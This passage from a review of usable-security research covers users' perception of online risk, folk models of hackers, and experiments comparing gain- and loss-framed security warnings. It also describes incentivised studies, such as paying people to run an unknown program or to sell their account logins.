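Rhee and colleagues asked for separate ratings instead of using the −3 to +3 scale, and considered this the more cautious method. But unbiased ratings would average out only if each step from "very low" to "very high" stood for the same increase in probability. The order of their results can also be explained without bias. Careful students know a lot about their own precautions, something about a friend's and nothing about an average person's, so they have the most reason to lower the rating for themselves.

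### The missing base rate

The base rate of an online harm, meaning how often it happens to a given group of people, is rarely known. Van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues (2017), in *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, describe data on security breaches as usually non-existent or unreliable. According to Rhee and colleagues, this is because victims never discover many of their losses and never report others. Van Schaik and colleagues nevertheless repeat an earlier claim that people underestimate their exposure to online hazards.

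Reported figures leave the actual risk very uncertain. The FBI's million complaints for 2025 come to about 0.6% of the 180 million online adults Herley counted in 2009. If incidents go unreported as often as the FTC's estimate implies losses do, the annual rate is nearer 9%. A user who guesses 3% could therefore be greatly overestimating or underestimating the risk.

Some studies compare people's beliefs with something easier to observe than the chance of serious harm, such as the state of their computers. Rhee and colleagues report that scans during the 2004 home visits by America Online and its partner showed that people underestimated the viruses and spyware on their computers and overestimated how often they updated their virus protection.

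*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) reports an exploratory study that exposed participants to several kinds of online deception. People who had rated themselves "secure" or "medium" at handling digital risks had overestimated themselves. Those who had rated themselves "very secure" or "insecure" were the most cautious. The paper also cites a study by Halevi and colleagues in which people's sense of their own risk did not predict how they responded to phishing.

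Other recent surveys have no such check. In *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026), a large majority of respondents thought their organisations had at least some protection against the attacks listed in the survey, while 37% said they never had a security audit. The paper treats this as a sign of overconfidence, but a firm can skip audits and still be safe, so a count of breaches would be a better test.

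In *Confident yet Concerned*, Adama, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 236 computing students, some of whom had been victims of cybercrime. Many were confident, while others worried about their own safety. An analysis of their attitudes divided them into two groups, one of which felt less prepared, a difference that an average across all users would hide.

### Rating hazards

Psychologists developed the *psychometric method* to explain why people fear some hazards more than others. According to van Schaik and colleagues, in 1969 Chauncey Starr used statistics on deaths and spending to try to infer which risks people accept. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues instead asked people to rate hazards on a set of scales.

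In *Perceptions of Computing Risks*, Garg and Camp applied nine of these scales to online threats. They collected 843 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 332 that passed their quality checks. Respondents first gave the least risky threat 10 points, a threat twice as risky 20 points, and so on. They then rated each threat from 1 to 7 on the nine scales. The table shows the correlation between the ratings on each scale and the points, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

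| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Correlation with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Not severe | Severe | 0.31 |
| Dread | People can think about it calmly | People dread it | 0.25 |
| Reach | One system at a time | Many systems at once | 0.15 |
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | 0.14 |
| Control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | −0.14 |
| Delay | Immediate | Delayed | −0.04 |
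| Newness | New | Old | −0.03 |
| Known to experts | Precisely | Not at all | 0.03 |
| Known to those exposed | Precisely | Not at all | 0.02 |

Of everything people rated about a threat, its severity had the most influence on how risky they considered it. Camp and Garg (2012), in *End user perception of online risk under uncertainty*, also found severity to be the biggest factor. Whether the harm would be delayed or was poorly understood made almost no difference, which does not fit well with the idea that users discount threats because they are remote and unfamiliar. All nine scales, together with details such as age and income, explained only about 15% of the variation in perceived risk.

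Identity theft had the highest median rating, at 22, and cookies had one of the lowest, at 10. Garg and Camp also included invented threats in the list and told people to rate only what they knew. Fifty people still rated one of the invented threats, "drone payload", and gave it a median of 14, the same as adware. Some ratings in such surveys are evidently reactions to a threat's name.

Other researchers have used different lists and scales. According to van Schaik and colleagues, Huang, Rau and Salvendy (2010) studied 21 hazards and found that severity, the number of people affected, the duration of the effects and a history of earlier incidents all predicted perceived risk. *An Exploration of Risk Characteristics of Information Security Threats* reports that two broader dimensions, dread and the unknown, distinguish one threat from another.

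Van Schaik and colleagues asked 436 students in Britain and the United States to rate 16 hazards. They rated identity theft, programs that record keystrokes, cyber-bullying and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) as the riskiest, and cookies and the harvesting of email addresses as the least risky. The differences were reliable but small.

The researchers criticised earlier work for averaging over hazards, because a pattern in the averages may not hold for one person judging one threat. The students they surveyed rated a hazard as riskier when they felt unable to control it, but students who felt less in control in general did not give higher risk ratings.

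Ratings of this kind show which threats people fear more, but not whether they fear any of them enough. The ratings also predicted the students' behaviour poorly, explaining only 3% to 4% of the variation in how often students said they used software against viruses and spyware. The clearest link was that students who felt able to control the risk from viruses said they used antivirus software more.

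### Users' own theories of attackers

Unlike rating scales, which use the researcher's categories, interviews let people describe attackers in their own words. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) looked for the theories home users rely on when deciding which advice to follow. According to lecture slides by Ur and Mondal (2018), *Mental Models; User Education*, the study consisted of 33 interviews of about 45 minutes each, with broad questions and hypothetical scenarios.

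Wash identified eight "folk models", four about viruses and other malicious software and four about hackers. People used them to justify ignoring some advice. For example, those who thought of viruses as a tool of criminals considered antivirus software important, while those who saw them as buggy software cared less about it. Garg and Camp add that none of the models led people to install updates for known security holes. Wash also explained how botnets (networks of home computers that attackers secretly control) exploit gaps in these models, so many computer owners take no steps against them.

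People can therefore feel safe for reasons other than optimism about themselves. Someone who believes that hackers target the rich may logically conclude that an ordinary person has little to fear. A true statistic about the average user would not correct that belief, because it does not show who the victims are.

Thirty-three interviews can show which theories exist but not how common they are. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, followed up by surveying American internet users. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they protected themselves. The survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the precautions came first, since people who take precautions may learn more about the threats.

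### Vague and specific warnings

If West is right that safety is too abstract to motivate people, a warning that describes a specific harm should work better than a vague one. Ma, Hasama and colleagues tested this in *Prospects for Improving Password Selection* (2022) with 762 Mechanical Turk workers who signed up for a trial news site.

Anyone who chose a weak or moderate password saw a message offering the chance to change it. A vague version gave only the password's strength. A specific version gave the time an attacker would need to guess the password, and warned of identity theft and the loss of personal information such as credit card details. Of those who saw the specific version, 18.2% ended up with a stronger password, compared with 15.6% of those who saw the vague one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.573).

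The test could have missed a real effect. Even if all 762 participants had seen a message, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points either way. The researchers also gave participants a username and email address to use on the site, so there was little personal information to steal. Two of the three versions of the buttons under the message mentioned "financial loss and identity theft", so about two-thirds of the people in the vague group would have read about specific harms anyway.

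The answers to the follow-up questions support the interviews more than they support West. The passwords people chose were related to their beliefs about whom hackers target, but not to their beliefs about the risks of a password attack.

### Reported and actual behaviour

Many of these surveys also asked people what they do to protect themselves. *Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) checked such answers against records of real updates. The records came from 517,932 home computers in the United States that ran Symantec's security software, and showed when each computer installed one of 11 updates to Flash, Adobe Reader, Opera or Firefox.

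The researchers found images of the messages that announced these updates and showed one message to each of 2,092 survey respondents. Some respondents said how soon they would install the update, and others said how soon they would advise a friend to. The median answer was "immediately" for a friend and "within a week" for oneself. The median in the records was "within a few weeks".

The true gap may be smaller than it looks. The records measure delay from the day the company released the update, while respondents counted from when they saw the message, which may have appeared days later. The records also cover updates from 2009 to 2012, while the survey dates from 2018. The researchers left out machines that never installed the update and respondents who said they would not, so the comparison covers how long people delay but not how often they refuse.

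People who usually updated quickly tended to do so again in both the survey and the records, but survey answers about general habits exaggerated the relationship. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no relationship, averaged 5.85 in the survey and 1.55 in the records. Similar caution applies to the self-reports in Søgnen and colleagues' survey of discount rates.

The survey was much worse at detecting the effect of a message's wording. In the records, people updated Flash faster when the message mentioned only security than when it also mentioned new features or stability, with an odds ratio of at least 3.3. Survey respondents made no such distinction. Those who gave a restart or lack of time as their reason for not updating were no more likely than others to have seen a message that mentioned a restart.

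The records also suggest that a restart slows people down. Users installed an Adobe Reader update more slowly when its message mentioned one, though the survey again showed no difference. But this finding comes from comparing two messages, and Reader users overall updated faster in 2010, when the restart message appeared, than in 2012, when the other one did. The effect therefore depends on the researchers' adjustment for how quickly each user had updated before.

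Surveys are a poor way to measure how heavily users weigh immediate costs, because respondents can agree to a restart without having to sit through it. Their advice to friends is more useful. Some may have given the answer that sounded responsible, but most knew that the update was worth installing at once when someone else would be interrupted. A low estimate of the risk is therefore unlikely to be the only reason people put updates off.

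## Experiments that describe the same security choice as a gain or a loss

West also argues that people gamble to avoid a sure loss, which even people who judge the risk correctly could do. Two users may agree that an attack has a 1% chance of costing them $500 and still choose differently, because one counts the outcomes as gains and the other as losses. Researchers look for this effect by presenting the same choice in a *gain frame*, which describes what a person can keep or win, and a *loss frame*, which describes what they can lose.

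An experimenter could describe the writer's update as either a loss or a gain. In the loss frame, the writer has $500 and can either lose $3 for certain by installing or take a 1% chance of losing all $500 by waiting. In the gain frame, the writer has nothing yet and can either receive $497 for certain by installing or take a 99% chance of receiving $500 by waiting. In both versions, installing leaves the writer with $497, and waiting leaves $500 or nothing with the same odds. If people install in one version and wait in the other, the description has changed their willingness to take a risk.

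Most studies of security warnings instead test which message persuades more people to install. They show one group a message such as "Install now and keep your money safe" and another group "If you wait, you could lose your money", then count how many people in each group install. Neither message mentions the $3 cost, so neither presents installing as a sure loss.

Prospect theory predicts that people will be less cautious when a choice is described as a loss than when the same outcomes are described as a gain. On the 1992 estimates, the writer would pay up to about $50 for protection in the gain version and $12.80 in the loss version, and so would install it for $3 in both. Designers, however, write loss-framed warnings to make people more careful. Such a warning can work whether or not people gamble on losses, because it may catch their attention, tell them about a harm they had not considered,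 or make an attack seem more likely.

### Taking a security risk to avoid losing money

Ravindran, Nah and Cheng, in *Effect of Probable and Guaranteed Monetary Value Gains and Losses*, proposed an experiment on appetite for risk. They predicted that users would take more security risks to avoid losing money than to make money. The experiment resembles West's example of a web page that will not display without an untrusted download, but users stand to gain or lose money instead of access to a page.

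Ravindran's master's thesis, *Impact of probable and guaranteed monetary value on cybersecurity behavior of users* (Missouri University of Science and Technology, 2018), compared four groups of participants, according to whether the money was a gain or a loss and whether it was guaranteed or only probable. There was no neutral group. Participants were no more willing to behave riskily to avoid a loss than to receive a gain.

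This result counts against West's account, which predicts that people take more risks when trying to avoid a loss. One null result cannot rule out a small difference, but the researchers expected a difference and designed the experiment to test for it.

The thesis also looked for a "tipping point", the expected amount of money at which people became willing to take the security risk. This amount was higher when the money was only probable than when it was guaranteed, for both gains and losses. Prospect theory can explain this, because people give certain outcomes extra weight. But the theory did not give a firm prediction beforehand, because its prediction depends on how large the probability is. The proposal had predicted that potential losses would affect risk-taking more than guaranteed ones, and the thesis predicted the opposite.

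### Lotteries for security professionals

Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, came closer to matching the outcomes. They recruited 78 people online, mostly working security professionals who were studying or had studied for a master's degree at Royal Holloway, University of London. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

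- The loss group started with $30 and faced three lotteries in which they could lose money.
- The gain group started with nothing and faced three lotteries in which they could win money.
- The step-by-step group received $10 before each of three lotteries in which they could lose money.

The largest gain or loss in any lottery was $10, so participants in every group could finish with anything from $0 to $30, before subtracting what they paid for protection. Participants stated the most they would pay to improve a lottery's odds, to improve its outcomes, or to avoid it altogether. The researchers subtracted the change in the lottery's expected value from each answer. A positive result meant the person was risk-averse, and a negative result meant they were risk-seeking. This partly makes up for the lack of a neutral group, because it measures how far each answer was from the protection's average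 value.

The frame significantly changed the professionals' attitudes to risk, so even people who manage risk for a living respond differently to equivalent descriptions. Each group had about 26 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants were also paid according to a separate lottery rather than the framed ones, but they did not know which lottery counted and so had a reason to take them all seriously.

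Overall, the professionals were risk-averse when the probability of a loss was small and risk-seeking when it was large, the same pattern Tversky and Kahneman found among students. In an earlier study by the same group, professionals were risk-averse at probabilities up to 15% and risk-seeking at 50%. Most attacks that an update prevents are rare for any one user, so the professionals' answers, like the students', give little support to West's view that people refuse protection because they would rather gamble.

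The researchers expected professionals to pay relatively more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it, but the professionals preferred paying to reduce it.

### Describing a download as safe or infected

Zhan's 2019 thesis, *Impact of framing and base size of computer security risk information*, used a download instead of a lottery. Participants from Mechanical Turk imagined that they had a new computer and needed expensive software for a project. They could buy it from a certified source or download it free from an uncertified one. Zhan had 178 participants after removing those who failed attention or comprehension checks.

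One group read how many earlier downloaders' computers "were safe and secure", for example 9 out of 10. The other read how many had been infected and had crashed, 1 out of 10 in the same example. There was no neutral version. Every participant saw the same 10% infection rate for 10, 1,000 and 100,000 downloaders, in random order and mixed with two decoys.

Participants rated the risk from 1 to 5. Those who read about infected computers gave an average rating of 3.83, compared with 3.10 for those who read about safe ones, a large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Ratings also rose with the number of downloaders, from 3.31 for 10 people to 3.45 for 1,000 and 3.64 for 100,000, although the infection rate stayed the same. The effect of framing was similar for all three group sizes.

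Zhan concluded that negative framing reduces risky behaviour, but tested this only indirectly. The thesis compared perceived risk under the two frames, then showed that people who perceived more risk were less willing to download the free software. It did not directly compare how many people in each group chose the risky download. The evidence linking perceived risk to willingness also consists of correlations between answers that the same people gave on one questionnaire. Someone who dislikes uncertified software will rate it as risky and decline it whichever frame they see.

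The two descriptions were not quite equivalent either. Only the people who read about infected computers learned that the computers had also "crashed unexpectedly". The positive version also left readers to infer what had happened to the remaining tenth.

Zhan based the predictions on prospect theory and on studies of a problem in which people choose between a certain and a risky way of fighting a disease. Zhan describes a version by Wang and Johnston (1995) with between 6 and 6,000 lives at stake. With 600 or 6,000 lives, more people gambled when the options described deaths than when they described lives saved. With 6 lives, the wording made little difference, and 64% gambled when the options described deaths, compared with 70% when they described lives saved.

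In Wang and Johnston's larger groups, the loss frame made people take more risks, while in Zhan's study it made the risky option look more dangerous. These results are compatible because the disease problem describes both options in the same terms, whereas Zhan reworded only the risky one. Zhan's experiment shows that "10% infected" alarms people more than "90% safe", but not whether people take more risks when facing losses.

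### Warnings about what people could lose

Other researchers have used framing to try to persuade people to behave safely. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) combined gain and loss frames with fictional past experiences of security problems, such as a near miss. Participants read about a dilemma, for example whether to download music, and advised a friend what to do. The more the description focused on loss, the more often they recommended the safe choice.

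Advice to a friend is weak evidence about what people would do themselves, because Redmiles and colleagues found that people advise friends to update sooner than they say they would update themselves. The two frames also differed in content. The gain version explained how the friend could avoid a virus, while the loss version stressed the danger of getting one.

Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues built a mock online shop in a laboratory at the University of Valencia to observe behaviour. They recruited 120 Spanish internet users aged 19 to 69, gave them money and had them buy a desktop wallpaper. Participants knew that a simulated attack could reduce their pay at the end and that safer behaviour made an attack less likely, but they did not know which behaviour affected the risk.

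A pop-up told all participants to navigate safely. It also told half of them that they could win the maximum final payment if they did, and the other half that they could lose part of it if they didn't. The message then moved to the top of the screen and stayed there. This comparison had no neutral group.

The researchers recorded five decisions and turned them into a hidden probability of attack, which began at 5% and could reach 65%. Participants could:

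- use a secure connection, which took 60 seconds and a typed password, or an instant insecure one;
- choose a strong or a weak password;
- fill in or leave blank eight optional boxes for personal details;
- pay €2 to a trusted vendor or get the same wallpaper free from an untrusted one;
- log out at the end or simply move on.

The average probability of attack was 28.4% for people who saw the loss message and 33.2% for those who saw the gain message (p = 0.019), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. After adjustment for trust in the vendor and knowledge of security, the difference was 4.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly four points.

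No single behaviour differed significantly between the groups. Everyone chose the secure connection, so that choice could not show any effect. Two other behaviours accounted for 3.4 of the 4.7 points between the groups' averages. After the loss message, eight more people chose the trusted vendor and nine more logged out.

Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues took the result as evidence that losses matter more to people than gains in security decisions. They note that people tend to accept risk when a choice is framed as a loss, but they base their prediction on the simpler idea that losses motivate more than gains, which they apply to decisions without risk. Participants faced a risk, however, and paying €2 for the trusted vendor was a sure loss that reduced it. People who gamble to avoid sure losses might have taken the free wallpaper instead. The experiment tested which message worked better,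 and the loss message was more effective than the gain message.

### The same messages in a larger online experiment

Two members of the same team had already compared these messages in a much larger experiment, reported in *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages* (van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego, 2016). They ran a similar online shop with 5,065 people in Germany, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants again bought a wallpaper and were again paid according to how safely they behaved. The researchers showed each of ten messages to about 500 people. The ten included the gain and loss messages and a neutral control that read only "Navigate safely."

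The table compares the two experiments. The online version did not count optional personal details and used six password rules instead of seven.

| Behaviour | Laboratory: gain | Laboratory: loss | Online: neutral | Online: gain | Online: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the secure connection | 100% | 100% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Password rules met, on average | 4.0 of 7 | 4.3 of 7 | 3.0 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 | 3.0 of 6 |
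| Optional details given, on average | 6.4 of 8 | 5.8 of 8 | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| Paid for the trusted vendor | 70% | 83% | 52% | 65% | 59% |
| Logged out | 20% | 35% | 18% | 19% | 19% |

The loss message's advantage in the laboratory disappeared online, where the two messages did not differ significantly on any behaviour. The gain message did slightly better at steering people to the trusted vendor (p = 0.059). People logged out equally often after either message, although logging out had contributed the most to the laboratory gap.

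Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego also averaged the behaviours into an index from 0 to 1. Participants scored an average of 0.51 with the neutral message, 0.53 with the loss message and 0.55 with the gain message. Only the gain message did significantly better than the neutral one, and the gain and loss messages did not differ significantly. On a similar index in the laboratory, the loss message had led by 0.07. With around 500 people per message, the online experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of that size.

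The comparison with the neutral message is less reliable because many people left before the end. Of the 17,700 people who entered the experiment, 5,322 finished. The share who left was 62.1% after the neutral message, 57.7% after the gain message and 58.0% after the loss message. The people who stayed may therefore differ between the neutral group and the other two. This matters less for comparing gain with loss, since people left those two groups at almost the same rate.

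The 2020 paper states that no study had measured how gain-framed and loss-framed security messages directly affect behaviour, and it does not cite the online experiment. Someone who read only that paper would think the evidence for loss framing is stronger than it is.

Two more messages in the online shop tested people's attitudes to risk. One said that 1 in 10 people who did not navigate safely would lose 90% of their points. The other said that 9 in 10 would lose 10%. The expected loss is 9% in both cases. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego predicted that the nearly certain loss would make people more careful. The 1992 estimates of prospect theory imply the opposite. People overweight a 10% chance, so the rare large loss would count about one and a half times as heavily as the likely small one. Both messages scored 0.61, so neither prediction held.

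That score is well above the 0.53 for the loss message without numbers. The odds gave people information that the simpler messages lacked, so this comparison is not a test of framing. But it suggests that telling people how likely an attack is may matter more than whether a message mentions winning or losing.

### Showing a weak password as a loss

The clearest advantage for a loss frame comes from the password experiments in *Prospects for Improving Password Selection*, where Amador, Ma and colleagues also compared the vague and specific warnings. The message that offered people a stronger password had two buttons, one to go back and one to continue, and the researchers varied the labels:

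| Frame | Button to go back | Button to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Offers a stronger password to reduce the risks of financial loss and identity theft | Creates the account with the current password |
| Neutral | Yes | No |
| Loss | Offers a stronger password | Ignores the risks of financial loss and identity theft and creates the account |

In the gain version, the current password is the reference point, and a stronger one is an improvement. In the loss version, the stronger password is the reference point, and keeping the current one means giving something up. Amador and colleagues call this the reference-dependence effect, and they predicted that the loss version would lead more people to choose a stronger password.

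In the first experiment, with 762 people from Mechanical Turk, 25.9% of those who saw the loss version went back and improved their password, compared with 14.2% for the gain version and 9.5% for the neutral one. The loss version did significantly better than both, and the gain version did not differ significantly from the neutral one.

In a second experiment, with 607 people from the research platform Prolific, the figures were 33.3% for the loss version and 12.8% for the gain version. This time the researchers also used a finer measure of password strength, the estimated number of guesses an attacker would need. By that measure, the passwords people finally chose were harder to crack after the loss version.

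This experiment gives better evidence than the laboratory study, partly because it had a neutral group. Without one, a gap between the gain and loss versions could mean that the loss version raised the rate or that the gain version lowered it. Here the gain version did not lower the rate, so the loss version must have raised it.

But the experiments do not show that reference points caused the effect, because the two versions also put the warning in different places. Someone who wants to finish signing up looks for the button that lets them continue. In the loss version, that button mentions financial loss and identity theft. In the gain version, the warning is on the other button, which a hurried user may never read. The loss version also makes people click a button that says they are ignoring a risk, which some may find embarrassing. A version that printed the risks on both buttons, or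 described them on the "continue" button without the word "ignore", would help separate these explanations.

The stakes were also low, because most participants would never use the account again. When the researchers asked people in the second experiment to explain their decision, about half answered as if the risk were real, while others pointed out that the account was not real. Participants who strengthened their password also avoided one of the main drawbacks of a strong password in ordinary life, because they did not have to remember it.

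According to Amador and colleagues, Qu and others (2019) also found that reference points helped to explain whether players in a laboratory game turned on 2FA. Money that people are given at the start of an experiment may feel different from money they earn, and a 2FA experiment with a simulated bank account compared the two.

### Results side by side

*Impact of digital nudging on information security behavior* (Sharma, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) later compared positive, negative and no framing in a phishing experiment. Some participants were also primed, meaning they were made to think about security risks beforehand. Priming led people to take fewer risks, but neither frame changed their behaviour.

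| Study | Outcome measured | Result | Neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravindran | Willingness to take a security risk for money | No difference between gain and loss | No |
| Mersinas and colleagues | Price offered to reduce or avoid a risk, compared with expected value | The frames led to different attitudes to risk | No |
| Zhan | Perceived risk of a download, from 1 to 5 | 3.83 for infected computers, 3.10 for safe ones | No |
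| Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues | Probability of a simulated attack, based on behaviour | 28.4% for loss, 33.2% for gain | No |
| van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego | Index of safe behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 for loss, 0.55 for gain, 0.51 for neutral | Yes |
| Amador and colleagues, first experiment | Share who improved a weak or moderate password | 25.9% for loss, 14.2% for gain, 9.5% for neutral | Yes |
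| Sharma and colleagues | Risky behaviour in a phishing study | Neither frame made a difference | Yes |

Other studies also have mixed results. According to Amador and colleagues, a 2021 study found that framing had no significant effect on whether people let iPhone apps track them, and Choe and others (2013) found that positive signals were better than negative ones at steering people away from apps with poor privacy. Zhan cites a study of Android apps by Chen and others (2015) in which positive framing made people take fewer risks. Zhan attributes this to people thinking of safety as a single quality but of risk as several, such as probability and consequences.

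Researchers have studied framing in health messages for much longer and have mostly found small effects. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues cite an analysis of 93 studies on disease prevention, in which gain-framed messages were slightly more persuasive, largely because they succeeded in promoting dental hygiene. They also cite a review of vaccination messages that found no overall difference. A large, general advantage for loss-framed security warnings would therefore be surprising.

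### Why the results disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. People give up nothing by saying how risky a download seems or what they would tell a friend, and a frightening description can easily change their answers. Both Zhan and Rosoff's team found such effects. When people had to act, for example by paying €2, the loss frame worked better than the gain frame in some experiments but not in others.

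Chance is a better explanation for the laboratory result than differences in stakes, which do not account for the remaining disagreement. The result rested on 17 decisions among 120 people, and the paper estimates that the study had only about a 64% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues argue instead that loss messages work when people care about the outcome, and that their participants cared because they could lose money. They cite a study of alcohol messages in which loss framing worked better for people who were more involved with the issue. But their argument does not explain why the loss message had no advantage in the online shop, where participants could also lose money, or why the largest effect came from the password experiments, where nothing was at stake.

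Wording and timing explain more. The password prompt appeared just after people had chosen a weak password and asked whether they wanted to change it. The shop's messages appeared at the start and told people to "navigate safely" without explaining how. Mentioning a loss will not make users log out if they do not know that logging out matters.

Results for other messages in the online shop support this. One message told people that they could easily reduce the chance of an attack and listed steps such as logging out and mixing letters, numbers and symbols in a password. Of those who saw it, 36% logged out, twice the rate for the neutral message, and their passwords met 3.4 of the six rules instead of 3.0. More people also paid the trusted vendor (63%, up from 52%), although the message did not mention vendors. This message improved all four behaviours, while the gain and loss messages improved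 only the choice of vendor.

In the password experiments, by contrast, suggestions for improving a password had no significant effect. Most people there already knew what to do, since 71% of those who went back made their password stronger. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego concluded that users often behave insecurely because they do not know what secure behaviour involves, which was probably true of logging out. But many of the people who kept a weak password could have chosen a better one, so they must have had another reason, perhaps the effort of thinking of another password and typing it in.

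## Experiments with real money at stake

The people who kept a weak password on the trial news site had nothing to lose. In an *incentivised experiment*, participants' choices affect their pay, so a careless choice can cost them money. The online wallpaper shops were incentivised, but shoppers could not tell whether logging out was worth the trouble because they did not know how much it reduced the risk.

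Researchers have since tried to measure more directly how much people value security. Some pay people to give up protection and record how little money it takes. Others give people money to look after, tell them the chance of losing it, and see whether they accept protection that is worth more than it costs.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, asked how much an attacker would have to pay people to run a program that might be malicious. In September 2010 they posted a job on Mechanical Turk that offered workers the chance to "get paid to do nothing". They told workers who accepted that they were helping with the "CMU Distributed Computing Project", an invented Carnegie Mellon University project. To be paid, workers had to download a program, run it for an hour on a Windows computer and then submit the code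 it displayed.

The instructions did not explain what the program did. It ran a timer and sent back a few details, such as the version of Windows and the names of the other programs running. The researchers posted the job for five weeks and raised the payment each week.

| Week | Payment | Viewed the job | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it | Share of those running it who kept it on for the full hour |
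|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% | 59% |
| 2 | $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% | 63% |
| 3 | $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% | 67% |
| 4 | $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% | 81% |
| 5 | $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% | 82% |

Of the people who saw the offer of one cent, 22% ran the program. Raising the payment to ten cents made no difference, but the share rose at 50 cents and again at a dollar. These are minimum figures, because a firewall could stop the program from reporting that it had run.

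The researchers also tested a Windows security prompt. Half of the downloads, chosen at random, asked for administrator access, which makes Windows Vista and Windows 7 ask the user to approve the program. Workers who received this version were about as likely to run it as those who received the other version. Some never saw the prompt, because Windows XP does not have it and users of newer versions can turn it off, so the test may understate its effect. The prompt also appeared only after people had decided to download the program.

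Christin and colleagues concluded that users "do not attach any significant economic value to the security of their systems". But the price a person accepts depends on how dangerous they think the program is, as well as on how much they value their computer. Suppose a worker expects a malicious program to do $500 of damage. Leaving effort aside, running it for $1 makes sense if the worker thinks the chance that it is malicious is below 1 in 500. For one cent, the chance would have to be below 1 in 50,000. Someone who trusts the program completely will run it for a cent however much they value their computer.

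The workers had some reason to trust the program. They had clicked through a research consent form before starting. On forums where Mechanical Turk workers rate jobs, users vouched for this one because it paid on time and antivirus software did not flag the program. Christin and colleagues point out that an attacker could arrange all of this. The workers' reasons were therefore weak, but this does not show that they ran the program believing it was dangerous. One forum user did fit the researchers' account. He wrongly believed that the program was scanning his computer for openings, and was happy to give up the information for the money.

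The prices are also hard to compare because they rose over time. By the fifth week the job had been paying workers for a month and had a good reputation on the forums, which could explain part of the rise from 22% to 43%. The mix of workers changed as well. Many ignore jobs that pay less than 50 cents, so the dollar job drew almost four times as many viewers as the one-cent job. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the share from developed countries rose from 9.4% at one cent to 23.4% at a dollar. About 54% of the computers in the three cheapest weeks had an up-to-date version of Windows, compared with 72% at 50 cents and 68% at a dollar. Offering different prices to randomly chosen workers in the same week would have avoided both problems.

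In the survey, workers also rated the danger of running programs downloaded through Mechanical Turk on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.43 among workers who received ten cents or less and 2.92 among those who received 50 cents or a dollar. Christin and colleagues read this as a sign that higher pay tempted people who should have known better. But people who place some value on security would also be expected to produce this pattern, since they would want more money for a job that looked more dangerous. The higher payment may also have raised the ratings itself, because a dollar for doing nothing could look suspicious.

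About 70% of the 513 survey respondents understood that running unknown programs was dangerous, and the researchers stress that all of them ran one once paid. But only workers who had finished the job, which required running the program, were invited to the survey. Even when the pay was a dollar, 57% of people who viewed the job did not run the program, and nobody asked them why. Some probably didn't want the bother, while others may have thought the risk too high.

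Christin and colleagues also suggest that people with well-protected computers take more risks, as drivers may go faster in safer cars. Computers with security software were somewhat more likely to be infected (17.6%, against 11.6% of those without), but people may have installed the software because their computers were already infected. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* (2025), an experiment on insurance against online attacks, gives the idea little support, since people who took out insurance kept up their security practices or improved them.

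### Selling the login to an account

A worker can believe that an unknown program is harmless, but giving a criminal your password is plainly dangerous. In *To Bid or Not to Bid*, Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026) invited 66 people, mostly students at two German universities, to sell the login to one of their own accounts. The team included Herley and Elissa Redmiles, who led the study of update messages. Participants heard that the team would post their username and password on a hacker forum, and that they could not change the password for a week after selling. In reality, the team never recorded any logins.

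Each participant wrote down the lowest sum they would accept for an account, or chose not to bid. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid, provided it was below a secret maximum. People do best in such an auction by stating their true minimum, because a higher bid can lose them a sale they wanted and a lower one can oblige them to sell for less than their minimum.

| Account | Share willing to sell at some price | Median bid |
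|---|---|---|
| Email | 29% | €20 |
| Social media | 48% | €10 |
| Services such as food delivery | 56% | €12 |
| News (17 people had one) | 65% | €0 |

Although 73% of participants bid on at least one account, 71% would not sell their email login at any price. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users place almost no value on security. Those who sold often picked an account with little in it. One man bid on a second Gmail account that he used only to sign up for websites, and another bid €10 on an old Facebook account from his early teens.

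Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the bids are a poor guide to what the accounts were worth. Nineteen people said they bid low because they wanted to win. Eight of the 17 winners asked had not believed that the logins would be published. Of 22 people asked about the university setting, 17 said it had affected their decision, mostly by making them feel safe. Christin and colleagues' program also appeared to come from a university, so trust in researchers may well have lowered the price there too.

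### A simulated bank with stated risks

To judge whether a choice is utility-optimal, both the researcher and the participant need to know the probability of harm. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) showed participants the risk on screen. The title refers to a saying among security experts that users will pick dancing pigs over security every time.

Researchers built a website that worked like an online bank and recruited 150 American workers from Mechanical Turk for a five-day game. Some participants started with $5 in their account and had to log in every day to keep it. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar for each daily login, up to $5. At the end, participants received whatever was left in the account.

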